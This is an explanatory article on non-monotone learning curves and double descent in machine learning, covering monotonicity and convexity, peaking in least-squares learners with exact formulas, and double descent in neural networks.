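# Non-monotone learning curves and double descent, and what they mean for predicting a learner's performance

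## What a learning curve is and what makes it well-behaved

In machine learning, a learning curve plots a trained model's error on new data against the number of training examples. People usually expect the curve to fall, quickly at first and then more slowly, and many curves do. Others climb to a peak and then fall, or reach their lowest point at a modest amount of data and then rise and never return to it, or stay flat for a long stretch and then drop suddenly. A related effect, double descent, can also appear when error is plotted against model size or length of training: the error falls, rises, and falls again. These shapes matter because engineers often train on a small sample and use the result to predict how well the model would perform with a larger one.

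*The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) traces the learning curve to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 reported how many repetitions a person needs to memorise longer and longer strings of meaningless syllables. Ebbinghaus tested recall of the same syllables the person had studied, whereas learning curves in machine learning normally show performance on examples that were not in the training set.

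### Risk and the expected curve

A supervised learning problem is a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), where x is an input, say a patient's measurements, and y is the output to predict, say a diagnosis. A training set Sₙ consists of n such pairs, each an independent sample from P. A learner A is a procedure that turns the training set into a predictor h = A(Sₙ). A loss function L(y, h(x)) puts a number on each mistake. The squared loss is (y − h(x))²; the zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a fresh pair from the same source:

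R(h) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(y, h(x)) ]

Under the zero-one loss the risk is simply the error rate. It still depends on which n examples happened to land in the training set, so the learning curve takes a second average, over all training sets of size n:

C(n) = E over Sₙ of [ R(A(Sₙ)) ]

For a few simple learners this has an exact formula. The one-nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example. If two equally common classes lie far apart, it errs only when all n training examples come from the wrong class, and C(n) = 2⁻ⁿ. Viering and Loog also give a case with overlap, in which x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the probability of one class equals x. There

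C(n) = 1/3 + (3n + 5) / (2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)),

which is 0.500 with one example, 0.425 with two and 0.392 with three, and settles towards one third.

Outside such toy problems, nobody knows P, so researchers estimate C(n) by training on several random subsets of each size and averaging the errors on held-out data. They do this only at selected sizes, which Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, call anchors. The best settings for a learner can change a lot with n, so tuning them only once gives a worse curve than the learner could achieve. Viering and Loog therefore advise making tuning part of the learner, so that it is repeated for every training set.

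### Other curves that go by similar names

A single training set that grows example by example has its own curve, R(A(Sₙ)), which is not averaged over training sets. This curve can rise simply because the latest examples were unrepresentative. Any one draw of extra data can be arbitrarily bad by chance, so Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, ask for improvement only in expectation.

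C(n) is already an average over training sets. The problem-average curve averages it again over a distribution of problems, a natural step for Bayesian statisticians because their prior is such a distribution. This second average can hide a rise in the curve for a single problem. Viering and Loog describe a learner that estimates a coin's probability of heads, starting from a uniform prior. Its loss is the negative log of the probability it gave to the outcome of the next flip. If the coin is fair, the starting estimate of one half is already perfect, and the expected loss is 0.693. One flip moves the estimate to 2/3 or 1/3 and raises the expected loss to 0.752. Averaged over coins of every bias according to the prior, however, the expected loss falls from 0.693 to 0.637 after the first flip. The problem-average curve never rises when the prior and the model are correct and the learner follows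 Bayes' rule, but the curve for a particular coin still can.

The training curve causes more confusion in practice. It shows error against the number of optimisation steps, or passes through the data (epochs), while the data stay fixed. Much of the neural network literature also calls this a learning curve, as Frank Rosenblatt did in his 1958 paper on the perceptron, an early single-layer neural network. Mohr and van Rijn call the training curve an "iteration" learning curve and the curve of error against training set size an "observation" learning curve. The iteration curve shows how much the learner can extract from a fixed set of examples by revisiting them, while the observation curve shows how its error changes as the set grows. Each point on an observation curve is roughly the final error of a training curve, averaged over training sets.

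Researchers also plot error against model size while n stays fixed. Viering and Loog call this a feature curve when size means the number of input features d, and mention "complexity curve" as one name for the general case. Error can be plotted as a surface over n and d. A learning curve is a slice through that surface at fixed d, and a feature curve is a slice at fixed n. Several theoretical results suggest that the ratio d/n matters most, which helps explain why the same instability can produce a peak in both curves.

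### What people use the curves for, and what they expect of them

Mohr and van Rijn group the uses of learning curves by the decision they inform: how much more data to collect, when to stop training, and which candidate models to discard early. Learning curves also help avoid the common mistake of ranking learners at only one sample size. Perlich and co-authors compared logistic regression with decision trees on 36 datasets. In 15 of them the curves crossed, with the simpler logistic regression ahead on small samples and the trees ahead on large ones.

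Most of these decisions assume that the learning curve has a particular shape. In *The Learning-Curve Sampling Method Applied to Model-Based Clustering*, Meek, Thiesson and Heckerman (2002) train on larger and larger samples and stop when future costs outweigh future benefits, on the premise that accuracy improves by less and less. In *Adaptive Scheduling for Adaptive Sampling in pos Taggers Construction*, Vilares Ferro, Darriba Bilbao and Vilares Ferro (2024) study programs that label each word of a text with its part of speech. Their working hypotheses are that accuracy strictly increases with the amount of data, cannot pass 100%, and follows a concave curve with a horizontal asymptote. Equivalently, error always falls, and by less and less. They call this an idealised frame, and the tagger they plot, trained on a corpus of American English, violates both conditions. Mohr and co-authors,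 who built an early large database of measured curves, likewise describe "more data leads to better performance" as a common assumption in methods that extrapolate learning curves to make decisions.

Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, report that the large majority of researchers and practitioners they talked to took it for granted that more data improves performance, and attributed any exception to the experimental set-up, the finite sample or too few repetitions. Loog and Viering later collected similar statements in print. In one textbook, the curve falls once the training set is larger than the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. Other authors call improvement with more data expected, widely accepted or conventional wisdom, and the meta-review of the 2019 paper called it "folk wisdom". This evidence comes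 from conversations and selected quotations rather than a poll, and the people who collected it had a thesis to argue. Algorithms that rely on the belief seem to be firmer evidence, since a rule that stops collecting data when the curve goes flat makes sense only if flat curves stay flat.

 The stopping rules in actual use are, in other words, better evidence of the belief than the quotations are.

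Learning theory may have encouraged this expectation. Its standard guarantees bound how far a learner's risk can exceed the lowest risk its model class allows, and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n or 1/√n as n grows. But as Loog and colleagues point out, the risk can still go up and down while staying within the bound.

### Monotone, convex, well-behaved

A learning curve is monotone if it never rises, that is, if C(n + 1) ≤ C(n) for every n. A flat curve meets this definition, so a learner can be monotone without improving as it gets more data.

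A curve is convex if it lies on or below every straight line between two of its points. For any three sizes a < m < b this means

C(m) ≤ [ (b − m)·C(a) + (m − a)·C(b) ] / (b − a).

For whole-number n, convexity means that the gain from one more example, C(n) − C(n + 1), never grows as n increases. The nearest-neighbour curve with overlapping classes is convex as well as monotone. Its second example lowers the error by 0.075 and its third by 0.033. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a database of measured learning curves, records how far each curve departs from both definitions. It measures the largest rise between any two measured training-set sizes and the largest height of the curve above a straight line joining two of its points, then tests whether noise could explain them.

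Authors disagree about which of these properties "well-behaved" covers. Viering and Loog require only that the curve be monotone. According to Mohr and van Rijn, the phrase comes from Provost, Jensen and Oates, whose 1999 work on progressive sampling (training on growing samples until the accuracy stops improving) required that the slope of an error curve never decrease. Yang, Yu and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on Progressive Sampling for Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, give the equivalent condition for a performance curve, that its slope never increases, and add the qualification "at the level of coarse granularity". Mohr and van Rijn describe convexity as stricter than the slope condition, but a curve whose slope never decreases is convex, so the two differ only if the slope condition is applied at coarse granularity, which allows small wiggles. Yang and colleagues use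 "well-behaved" in both senses, first for a performance curve that never falls and then for the slope condition.

Here, as in Yan and colleagues' work, a well-behaved learning curve is both monotone and convex. A curve that violates either condition is ill-behaved.

If the loss has an upper limit, a curve that is convex over all n never rises, so requiring monotonicity as well is redundant. Suppose a convex curve rises by δ between n = m and n = m + 1. Its slope can never decrease afterwards, so every further example adds at least δ, and after k examples the risk is at least C(m) + kδ. For large enough k, this exceeds any upper limit, such as 1 for an error rate. The squared loss generally has no upper limit, so the argument fails for it.

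It also fails on a finite range, and measured curves only ever cover a finite range. For example, error rates of 0.30 at n = 100, 0.20 at n = 200 and 0.22 at n = 300 are convex, because the straight line from the first point to the last passes through 0.26 at n = 200, above the curve. Yet the error rises between the last two points. One of the measured curves that Yan and colleagues show as illustrations is also convex and non-monotone.

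### Convexity depends on the axis

Stretching the horizontal axis unevenly can make a convex curve non-convex, but a falling curve still falls. This matters because researchers usually plot learning curves against log n and space their anchors on that scale.

Consider C(n) = exp(−bn) with b > 0. Its second derivative with respect to n is b²·exp(−bn), which is always positive, so the curve is convex in n. Now write u = ln n. The second derivative with respect to u is

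bn(bn − 1)·exp(−bn),

which is negative whenever n is below 1/b. On a logarithmic axis the same curve bends the wrong way until n reaches 1/b. With b = 0.01 the change comes at n = 100:

| n | exp(−0.01n) | Drop since the previous row | Drop per added example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.779 | – | – |
| 50 | 0.607 | 0.172 | 0.0069 |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.239 | 0.0048 |
| 200 | 0.135 | 0.233 | 0.0023 |
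| 400 | 0.018 | 0.117 | 0.0006 |

Each additional example brings a smaller gain than the last, but the gain per doubling of the training set grows before it shrinks. A power law such as n⁻ᵇ, by contrast, is convex whether n is plotted on a linear or a logarithmic scale.

The definition above uses n itself, as do Yan and colleagues, who criticise the earlier analysis by Mohr and co-authors for treating logarithmically spaced anchors as if they were evenly spaced. With anchors at 16, 32 and 64, for example, the straight line at 32 on the n axis gives weight 2/3 to C(16) and 1/3 to C(64), whereas even spacing gives each one half. If the errors are 0.40, 0.34 and 0.25, the correct line is at 0.35, above the error of 0.34, so the curve passes. Even spacing puts the line at 0.325, below 0.34, and produces a false violation.

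### Degrees of monotonicity

Everything so far concerns one learner on one problem. Since the distribution behind a real problem is unknown, it would be more useful to know that a learner behaves well on all of them. Loog and colleagues define four properties, each for a given loss:

- A learner is *locally monotone* for a distribution D and a size n if one more example does not raise its expected risk: E[ R(A(Sₙ₊₁)) − R(A(Sₙ)) ] ≤ 0.
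- It is *locally Z-monotone* at size n if this holds for every distribution on the domain Z, the set of all possible examples.
- It is *weakly Z-monotone* if there is some size N from which onwards it is locally Z-monotone at every n.
- It is *globally Z-monotone* if N can be 1.

The weak version allows for learners whose curve peaks at a training set size that depends on the number of input features. Such learners can't be expected to behave well at every n, but they might beyond some N.

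Loog and colleagues prove that one familiar learner is globally monotone on any bounded domain: fitting a normal distribution with known covariance and unknown mean. The learner's estimate is the average of the n observations. In one dimension, with the squared distance as the loss, the risk works out to

C(n) = σ²(1 + 1/n),

where σ² is the variance of the data. The first part is the unavoidable spread of a new observation and the second is the error of the average, which shrinks with every example whatever the distribution looks like. This curve is convex as well.

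Their other example, the "memorize" algorithm, shows that a learner can be monotone without learning anything, because monotonicity only requires that it not get worse. The algorithm stores its training set, returns the majority label for any input it has stored, and gives a default label to everything else. Under the zero-one loss it is monotone for every distribution. But if inputs are continuous measurements that never repeat exactly, it returns the default label for every new input, and its learning curve is flat.

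Global monotonicity is defined over every distribution on the domain, so a single rise in a learner's expected curve disproves it, but falling curves on some distributions cannot prove it.

### A curve that falls without being convex

A phase transition, a sudden drop in the learning curve, shows most clearly that a curve can meet one half of "well-behaved" without the other. Viering and Loog constructed a simple example with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and 100 features. The first 99 features are noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. The last is the label divided by 100, so it is always +0.01 or −0.01 and its sign identifies the class. The learner is the pseudo-Fisher linear discriminant, which fits a weighted sum of the features to the labels by least squares. When many sets of weights fit equally well, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

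The learner needs a weight of 100 to turn a feature value of 0.01 into a label of 1. With fewer than 100 examples, it can usually fit the training labels with much smaller weights spread over the noise features. Those weights are useless on new data, so the error rate stays close to one half. At n = 100 there are as many equations as unknown weights, and the only solution puts a weight of 100 on the informative feature and zero on all the noise features, which brings the error rate down to zero.

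The curve is monotone for practical purposes, since it is nearly level, falls once and then stays at zero. But it is far from convex. A straight line from n = 50 to n = 100 passes through an error of about 0.25 at n = 75, where the curve is still near 0.5. Viering and Loog, who require only that a well-behaved curve be monotone, place phase transitions "at the brink of becoming ill-behaved". Yan and colleagues also require convexity, so the curve is ill-behaved by their definition.

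Most of the theory behind such jumps concerns the perceptron with weights restricted to two values, in the limit of very large samples and many input features. This perceptron typically performs no better than guessing over a long plateau, then improves abruptly. Some theorists expect the change to be more gradual in real settings, but progressive sampling would still fail. In the constructed example, someone who stopped at n = 99 because the curve had been flat from the start would have missed the improvement at n = 100.

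## Peaking in least-squares learners

The phase transition just described requires labels that are an exact linear function of the features. With noisy labels, the same kind of learner gets worse near the same sample size. Its error rises as n approaches the number of features d, reaches a maximum near n = d, and then falls again. Researchers call this peaking, or sample-wise double descent. It is probably the first kind of ill-behaved learning curve studied, and an exact formula describes it for linear regression.

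### Why the error explodes near n = d

Suppose the true relationship is y = b·x + e, where x contains d features, b contains the d true weights, and e is noise with mean zero and variance s². Write the n training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and their outputs as a vector y. Least squares chooses the weights w that minimise the squared error |Xw − y|² on the training set. With more examples than features, there is normally one best w. With fewer, infinitely many w fit the training data exactly, and minimum-norm least squares, like the pseudo-Fisher classifier above, takes the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. In both cases the solution is w = X⁺y, where X⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse that exists for every matrix.

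Nakkiran (2019) points out in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* that gradient descent on the squared error reaches the same weights as this tie-breaking rule if it starts from zero. Anyone who trains an unpenalised linear model this way to convergence is therefore using minimum-norm least squares.

Substituting the true relationship for y splits the fitted weights into a signal part and a noise part:

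w = X⁺Xb + X⁺e

When n is at least d, the signal part equals b, so all of the error comes from the noise part. When n is below d, the signal part is the projection of b onto the space that the training inputs span, and whatever lies outside that space is lost. The noise part has an expected squared length of

(s²/n) · Σ 1/λᵢ,

where the λᵢ are the nonzero eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix XᵀX/n. Each eigenvalue measures how much the training inputs vary along one direction. If they hardly vary along some direction, the outputs contain almost no information about the weight there, and least squares divides the noise by a number close to zero.

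The smallest case has one feature and one example. The fitted weight is then y/x = b + e/x, where b is the true weight and e is the noise. If x is 0.01 and e is 0.5, the fitted weight is wrong by 50.

With more features, tiny eigenvalues appear even when the true variance is not small in any direction. Suppose the features are independent standard normal variables, which are isotropic, meaning that the true variance is 1 in every direction. The sample eigenvalues scatter around 1, and for large n and d the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory places the nonzero ones between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))². For 100 features, the lower end is about 0.47 at n = 1,000, 0.086 at n = 200, 0.002 at n = 110 and zero at n = 100. As n falls below 100, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue rises again, to about 0.17 at n = 50.

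Nakkiran also looks at what one additional example does. Below the threshold, the learner has to fit each new output exactly without disturbing the earlier fits, so it can only move the weights along r, the part of the new input that is perpendicular to all the earlier inputs. A prediction error of size 1 on the new example moves the weights by 1/|r|. After n examples, |r|² averages d − n. With d = 100, the 51st example has an |r|² of about 50, so the weights move by about 0.14. For the 100th example, |r|² averages 1 and is often much smaller, so the same error can move the weights much further. Past n = d, an exact fit generally no longer exists, so the learner no longer has to reproduce every noisy output, and further examples average the noise out.

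### The exact curve

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the risk at every finite n and d for isotropic normal features and normal noise. Subtracting the noise variance s², which no predictor can avoid, leaves the excess risk:

- for n ≤ d − 2: E(n) = |b|²(1 − n/d) + s²·n/(d − n − 1)
- for n = d − 1, d or d + 1: E(n) is infinite
- for n ≥ d + 2: E(n) = s²·d/(n − d − 1)

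They credit the half with n ≥ d to Breiman and Freedman, who worked it out in 1983.

When n < d, the training inputs span a randomly oriented n-dimensional space, which on average captures a share n/d of |b|². The first term of the formula is the share it misses. The noise term depends on the average of the inverse of XXᵀ. Each of the n diagonal entries of that inverse is one divided by a chi-squared variable with d − n + 1 degrees of freedom. The average of one over a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom is 1/(k − 2) when k > 2, which gives the n/(d − n − 1) in the formula, and is infinite when k is 1 or 2. For n ≥ d, the same argument applies with n and d exchanged. The average is therefore infinite at exactly three sample sizes, d − 1, d and d + 1.

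Here is the curve for d = 100, |b|² = 1 and s² = 0.25:

| n | Missed signal | Amplified noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.755 |
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 2.60 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 24.50 | 24.52 |
| 99–101 | – | – | infinite |
| 102 | 0 | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| 110 | 0 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| 134 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
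| 200 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the peak, the learner performs best with about 50 examples. It then needs about 134 to do equally well, so adding 84 examples gives no improvement. Between n = 74 and n = 126, it does worse than a predictor that always answers zero, which has an excess risk of 1.

From n = 0 to its low point at n = 49, the curve is monotone and convex. Someone extrapolating from that stretch could not tell from its shape alone that the curve is about to rise. They could predict the rise from the value of d, which anyone fitting the model knows.

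The formula also gives the range of n over which the error stays above its low point before the peak. For large d, and s smaller than |b|, that low point comes at about n = d(1 − s/|b|), and the error returns to the same level at about n = d(1 + s/(2|b| − s)). Less noise makes this range narrower. Nakkiran simulated 1,000 features with s = 0.1 and |b| = 1, for which the range runs from about 900 to about 1,053 examples. If the noise is stronger than the signal, the error rises from the first few examples to the threshold, with no initial fall.

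Nakkiran describes the rise as an unusual trade-off between bias and variance. The bias is the squared distance between b and the fitted weights averaged over training sets. It equals |b|²(1 − n/d)², which shrinks as the inputs span more directions. The variance, which measures how far the weights from one training set stray from that average, grows without limit as n approaches d. The trade-off is unusual because only the amount of data changes, whereas in textbook accounts it usually comes from making the model more flexible.

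At the three points where the average error is infinite, rare training sets with an extremely small eigenvalue dominate the average. Any single training set gives a finite error with probability one, so an experimenter who repeats the training a few dozen times sees a tall spike whose height changes from run to run. On either side of these points, the error rises for typical training sets too. Belkin and colleagues prove that, when n/d is well away from 1 and the problem is large, the error from a single training set is close to the average with high probability. Li, Xie and Wang (2020), in *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator*, also derive how the risk is distributed around its limit. This lets them compare confidence intervals at different sample sizes and confirm, under certain assumptions, that the larger sample does worse.

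### The pseudo-Fisher classifier and thirty years of earlier work

The peak first appeared in classification. Fisher's linear discriminant separates two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Its weights are S⁻¹(m₁ − m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the average inputs of the two classes and S is the sample covariance matrix. With fewer examples than features, S has no inverse, and the pseudo-Fisher linear discriminant uses the pseudoinverse S⁺ instead. As in the phase-transition example, this amounts to minimum-norm least squares on the labels. Any part of the labels that a linear function of the features cannot fit acts as noise. The error rate cannot grow without bound as the squared loss can, but when amplified noise dominates the weights, they point in a nearly random direction, and with two equally common classes the error rate approaches one half.

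Vallet, Cailton and Refregier published the first such learning curve in 1989, using artificial data. They called the method the pseudo-inverse solution and found that some form of regularisation helps. A year later, Opper, Kinzel and co-authors developed a first theory using methods from statistical physics. They let the number of features grow without limit while holding the ratio of n to d fixed, and proved that in certain settings the error falls as soon as the ratio moves away from 1 in either direction. Physicists often plotted error against this ratio. In 1991, Le Cun, Kanter and Solla explained the non-monotone behaviour of unregularised linear regression by the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, as most later accounts do.

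Raudys and Duin (1998) moved from infinite to finite samples. Assuming that each class is normally distributed, they split the error of the pseudo-Fisher classifier, approximately, into three terms. The first measures the error in estimating the class means, and the second measures the loss from using only the dimensions that the data span. Both shrink as n grows. The third measures the error in estimating the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Below n = d, this term gets worse with more data, because each new example adds another eigenvalue to estimate and the estimates get worse overall. Many of these eigenvalues are small, and the classifier uses their inverses, so small errors have large effects. The second and third terms correspond closely to the two terms in the regression formula.

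Their colleagues in Delft tried several ways of moving the learner off the peak. Also in 1998, Skurichina and Duin added pure-noise features to the pseudo-Fisher classifier at n = d, and its performance improved. This is what one would expect if the peak comes from n and d being equal, although noise features are usually thought to hurt performance. Krijthe and Loog (2016) added unlabelled examples, which improve the estimate of the covariance matrix, and found that these can flatten the peak or make it worse. In 2000 Duin published feature curves for real datasets that fall, rise and fall again.

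Little of this work was widely known when Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal introduced the name "double descent" in 2019. They plotted error against model complexity and reported that the second descent had been historically overlooked. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) objected in a letter to the journal, *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, and listed most of the work above. They wrote that Duin's feature curves look quite similar to those in the 2019 paper. They had a stake, since much of the neglected work came from their own group, but the publication dates are not in dispute. They also granted that the 2019 paper went well beyond least squares, to random forests and small neural networks.

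### What a peak needs

Peaking can occur even when the model class contains the true relationship, whereas many other ill-behaved learning curves arise because it does not. In the worked example, the truth is linear, the learner fits linear functions, and the curve plots the same loss that the learner minimises. The learner is also consistent, since its excess risk goes to zero as n grows.

Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, say that a peak requires a "pathological signal" to enter an "amplifier". The pathological signal is anything in the outputs that the model cannot represent, whether measurement noise or real structure that the model leaves out. The amplifier is a set of small eigenvalues. They reconstructed sea surface temperatures at 44,219 locations from a small number of sensors by fitting the weights of 100 spatial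 patterns to the sensor readings, so sensors take the place of training examples and patterns the place of features. They ran all 16 combinations of four choices: careful or random placement of the sensors, noise or no noise, temperature maps with or without the detail that 100 patterns cannot express, and plain or regularised least squares. Plain least squares produced a spike when noise or unmodelled detail was present, usually near 100 sensors but sometimes earlier. With neither, it recovered the map perfectly once there were at least as many sensors as patterns. The regularised fits had no spike.

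The formula by Belkin and colleagues has the same two parts. Their learner is given only some of the relevant features, and the squared weights of the missing features are added to s². Suppose the outputs contain no noise, but half of |b|² belongs to missing features. The peak is then as high as if the learner had every relevant feature and the noise variance were |b|²/2. If the learner has every relevant feature and there is no noise, the amplified term disappears and the excess risk falls linearly to zero at n = d. The phase-transition example had no peak for the same reason.

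It is possible to remove the amplifier and keep the noise. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, study a signal made of D frequencies, which the learner observes at n randomly chosen points and fits with p randomly chosen frequencies. When p is smaller than D, their limiting error is infinite at n = p even without noise, because the omitted frequencies act as noise. When the learner uses all D frequencies, the error for a signal of total energy 1 and noise of total energy σ² is

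1 + (σ² − 1)·n/D,

a straight line. The rows of the complete Fourier matrix are perpendicular to one another, so every new observation is entirely new information, no small eigenvalue ever forms, and the noise passes through at its original size. The line falls if the noise is weaker than the signal and rises if it is stronger, but it has no peak.

Whether the error peaks also depends on the learner. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the widest possible margin. In experiments by Duin and by Skurichina and Duin, the linear SVM's error fell steadily where the pseudo-Fisher classifier's error peaked. Theoretical work on the perceptron of optimal stability, a close relative of the SVM, is consistent with this result, as is Opper's later analysis of the SVM itself. A plausible reason is that least squares has to fit the labels +1 and −1 exactly, whereas an SVM only needs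 each training example to be far enough on the correct side, so nothing special happens when the number of examples n equals the number of features d. However, Viering and Loog report that Spigler and co-authors found double descent in feature curves with the squared hinge loss, a loss of the kind SVMs use, and that the peak was typically at an n larger than d. It is therefore safer to conclude that changing the loss can remove the peak from n = d, but may only move it elsewhere.

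### More than one peak

With isotropic features, all directions become hard to estimate at the same sample size. If some features vary much more than others, the error can peak more than once. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, simulated 30 features, 15 with variance 10 and 15 with variance 1. Nearly all of the true weight was on one of the low-variance features. Averaged over 5,000 training sets, the error of unregularised least squares peaked near n = 15 and again at n = 30. Near n = 15, the learner has about as many examples as high-variance features. It fits the outputs mainly with those features, and the low-variance features' contribution to the outputs acts largely as additional noise.

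This seems to conflict with *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026), which notes that analyses of double descent usually assume a covariance matrix without zero eigenvalues, and that the curve has one peak under this assumption. The 30-feature simulation satisfies the assumption but has two peaks. The paper probably counts only peaks where the smallest nonzero eigenvalues of the sample covariance go to zero, which happens in the simulation only at n = 30. At n = 15, the low-variance features add a little variation in every direction, which keeps the eigenvalues small but positive, so the first peak is finite. The paper shows that covariance matrices with zero eigenvalues, together with dependence in the data, can produce several peaks of the stricter kind, and it works out where they can occur.

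The expected peak can also be absent when the feature covariance matrix has zero or nearly zero eigenvalues. *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2025) derives a risk formula containing the factor 1/(1 − α), where α approaches the rank of this matrix divided by n as the ridge penalty goes to zero. For full-rank features, the factor diverges at n = d in this limit. The paper compares this case with a linear echo state network, a recurrent network in which training changes only the output weights. The influence of old inputs fades so fast in this network that most of its features are numerically negligible, the rank is far below d, and the test error has no peak near n = d. The number of features therefore reliably predicts the peak's location only if none of the features are negligible.

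In a nonlinear model, the number of weights can differ from the number of inputs, and the learning curve can peak where the number of training examples, n, equals either one. *Triple Descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli, 2020) analyses random-feature regression, which passes d inputs through a fixed layer of p random units with a nonlinear activation function and then fits the p output weights by ridge regression. With moderate noise, the learning curve has a single peak, at n = p. When the noise variance exceeds that of the signal, a lower peak can also appear at n = d.

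Their explanation again relies on eigenvalues. In large problems, the output of the random layer behaves like a linear function of the inputs, which has only d independent directions, plus an unrelated random part that spans all p directions. At n = d, the eigenvalues of the linear part come closest to zero, but the random part raises them, much as a ridge penalty would. The resulting soft peak is caused entirely by label noise. At n = p, nothing raises the smallest eigenvalues. The peak there occurs even with noise-free labels, because the fitted function is also extremely sensitive to the random draw of the first layer.

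The relative size of the two peaks depends on how close to linear the activation function is, which d'Ascoli and colleagues measure on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is linear. The absolute value scores 0, ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) scores 0.5, and the hyperbolic tangent scores about 0.92. In their calculations, the peak at n = d is visible only when the score is above roughly 0.8 and the noise is strong. They also saw both peaks in small trained networks.

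The number of peaks seems to have no upper limit. d'Ascoli and colleagues cite work by Chen, Min, Belkin and Karbasi, who designed covariance matrices that give linear regression any number of peaks. Those matrices are artificial, but a second peak also appeared in a natural case, where the features fell into two groups with different variances.

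## Double descent in neural networks

For a linear model, the number to compare with n is the number of features d. A neural network has no obvious equivalent of d, because the number of examples it can fit depends on its size, how long it is trained and how regular the labels are. Researchers therefore use the interpolation threshold, the point at which a model can only just fit its training data exactly. A network can cross this threshold when its size, training time or number of training examples changes, and its test error can peak at any of these crossings.

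### One threshold, three routes

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, put the three routes on one scale. They define the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure T as the largest number of examples on which T still reaches nearly zero training error:

EMC(T) = max { n : E over Sₙ of [ training error of T(Sₙ) ] ≤ ε }

"Deep Double Descent" uses ε = 0.1 and states that it has no principled way to choose this value. T is the whole training procedure, so a wider network or a longer training run raises the EMC. Random labels lower it because they are harder to fit than correct ones. The VC dimension does not depend on labels or training time, so it cannot locate a peak that moves with both.

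| Form | What changes | What stays fixed | How the model crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-wise | number of weights | data, training steps | EMC rises past n |
| Epoch-wise | training steps | data, model | EMC rises past n |
| Sample-wise | n | model, training steps | n rises past EMC |

Only the sample-wise form appears in a learning curve, and it runs in the opposite direction from the other two. With few examples, the network has more than enough capacity to fit them all exactly. Each new example reduces the spare capacity until the network can only just fit them all, and with more examples than that it no longer can.

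Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that raising the EMC lowers the test error when the EMC is well below or well above n, but may raise or lower it when the two are close. They can't yet say how close, since the width of this critical interval varies with the data and the training procedure. The conjecture is therefore more useful for explaining a known peak in test error than for predicting a new one.

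### From random features to trained networks

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2019), the paper that named double descent, obtained its cleanest curve with random Fourier features. The learner passes each image through N fixed random wave functions and fits N output weights for each class by minimum-norm least squares. On 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the error peaked at N = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell below its lowest value before the peak. Since training changes only the output weights, this is the least-squares peak again, plotted against the number of features.

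They then trained every weight of a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. The network has to match ten outputs for each digit, one per class, so the threshold should lie near 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 weights. The peak appeared there, in a network with only about 50 hidden units.

All models past the threshold fit the training data perfectly, so training error can't explain why the larger ones do better. Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to smoothness. A larger class of functions contains more exact fits, and some of them are smoother than any in the smaller class. They illustrate this with ten data points on a line. A fit with 40 random features had coefficients with a (rescaled) norm of about 695, while a fit with 4,000 features had a norm of about 159 and looked smoother. This explanation depends on training picking the smooth fits. Minimum-norm least squares does so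 by definition, but for networks this was a conjecture with some support.

In the network experiment, the training procedure changed at the threshold, where the peak was, and this became important later. Below the threshold, Belkin and colleagues started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one so that the training error would keep falling with size. Above it, they started from random weights. When they ran the MNIST experiment with random starts throughout, the results varied much more from run to run, but the peak was still there.

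They suggest several reasons why few people had noticed the effect. The peak is narrow, so a coarse search over model sizes can miss it. Statisticians usually worked with a fixed set of features or smoothed their fits, and practitioners usually stopped training once the test error stopped improving.

### Deep networks and the translation experiments

In 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues turned to the architectures in use at the time. They varied the width of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, and of a five-layer convolutional network, and trained them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Many runs lasted 4,000 epochs, far longer than usual. In some runs, they added label noise by giving each training label a chance of up to 20% of being replaced with a random one.

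With label noise, the test error of the ResNets on CIFAR-10 rose to a clear peak at the width where the training error reached zero. Without label noise, the test error only plateaued. On CIFAR-100, however, the peak appeared even with the original labels. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that noise as such is not the cause. They imagine labels that are produced by a fixed, reversible rule but look random to the network. A perfect classifier could undo the rule, yet the network would behave exactly as it does with true noise. The peak depends on how much of the labelling the network cannot represent, as in least squares, where omitted features act as noise.

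Other changes moved the peak in the direction that the EMC predicts. Random crops and flips of the training images, which give the network more to fit, moved the peak towards wider networks, as did more label noise.

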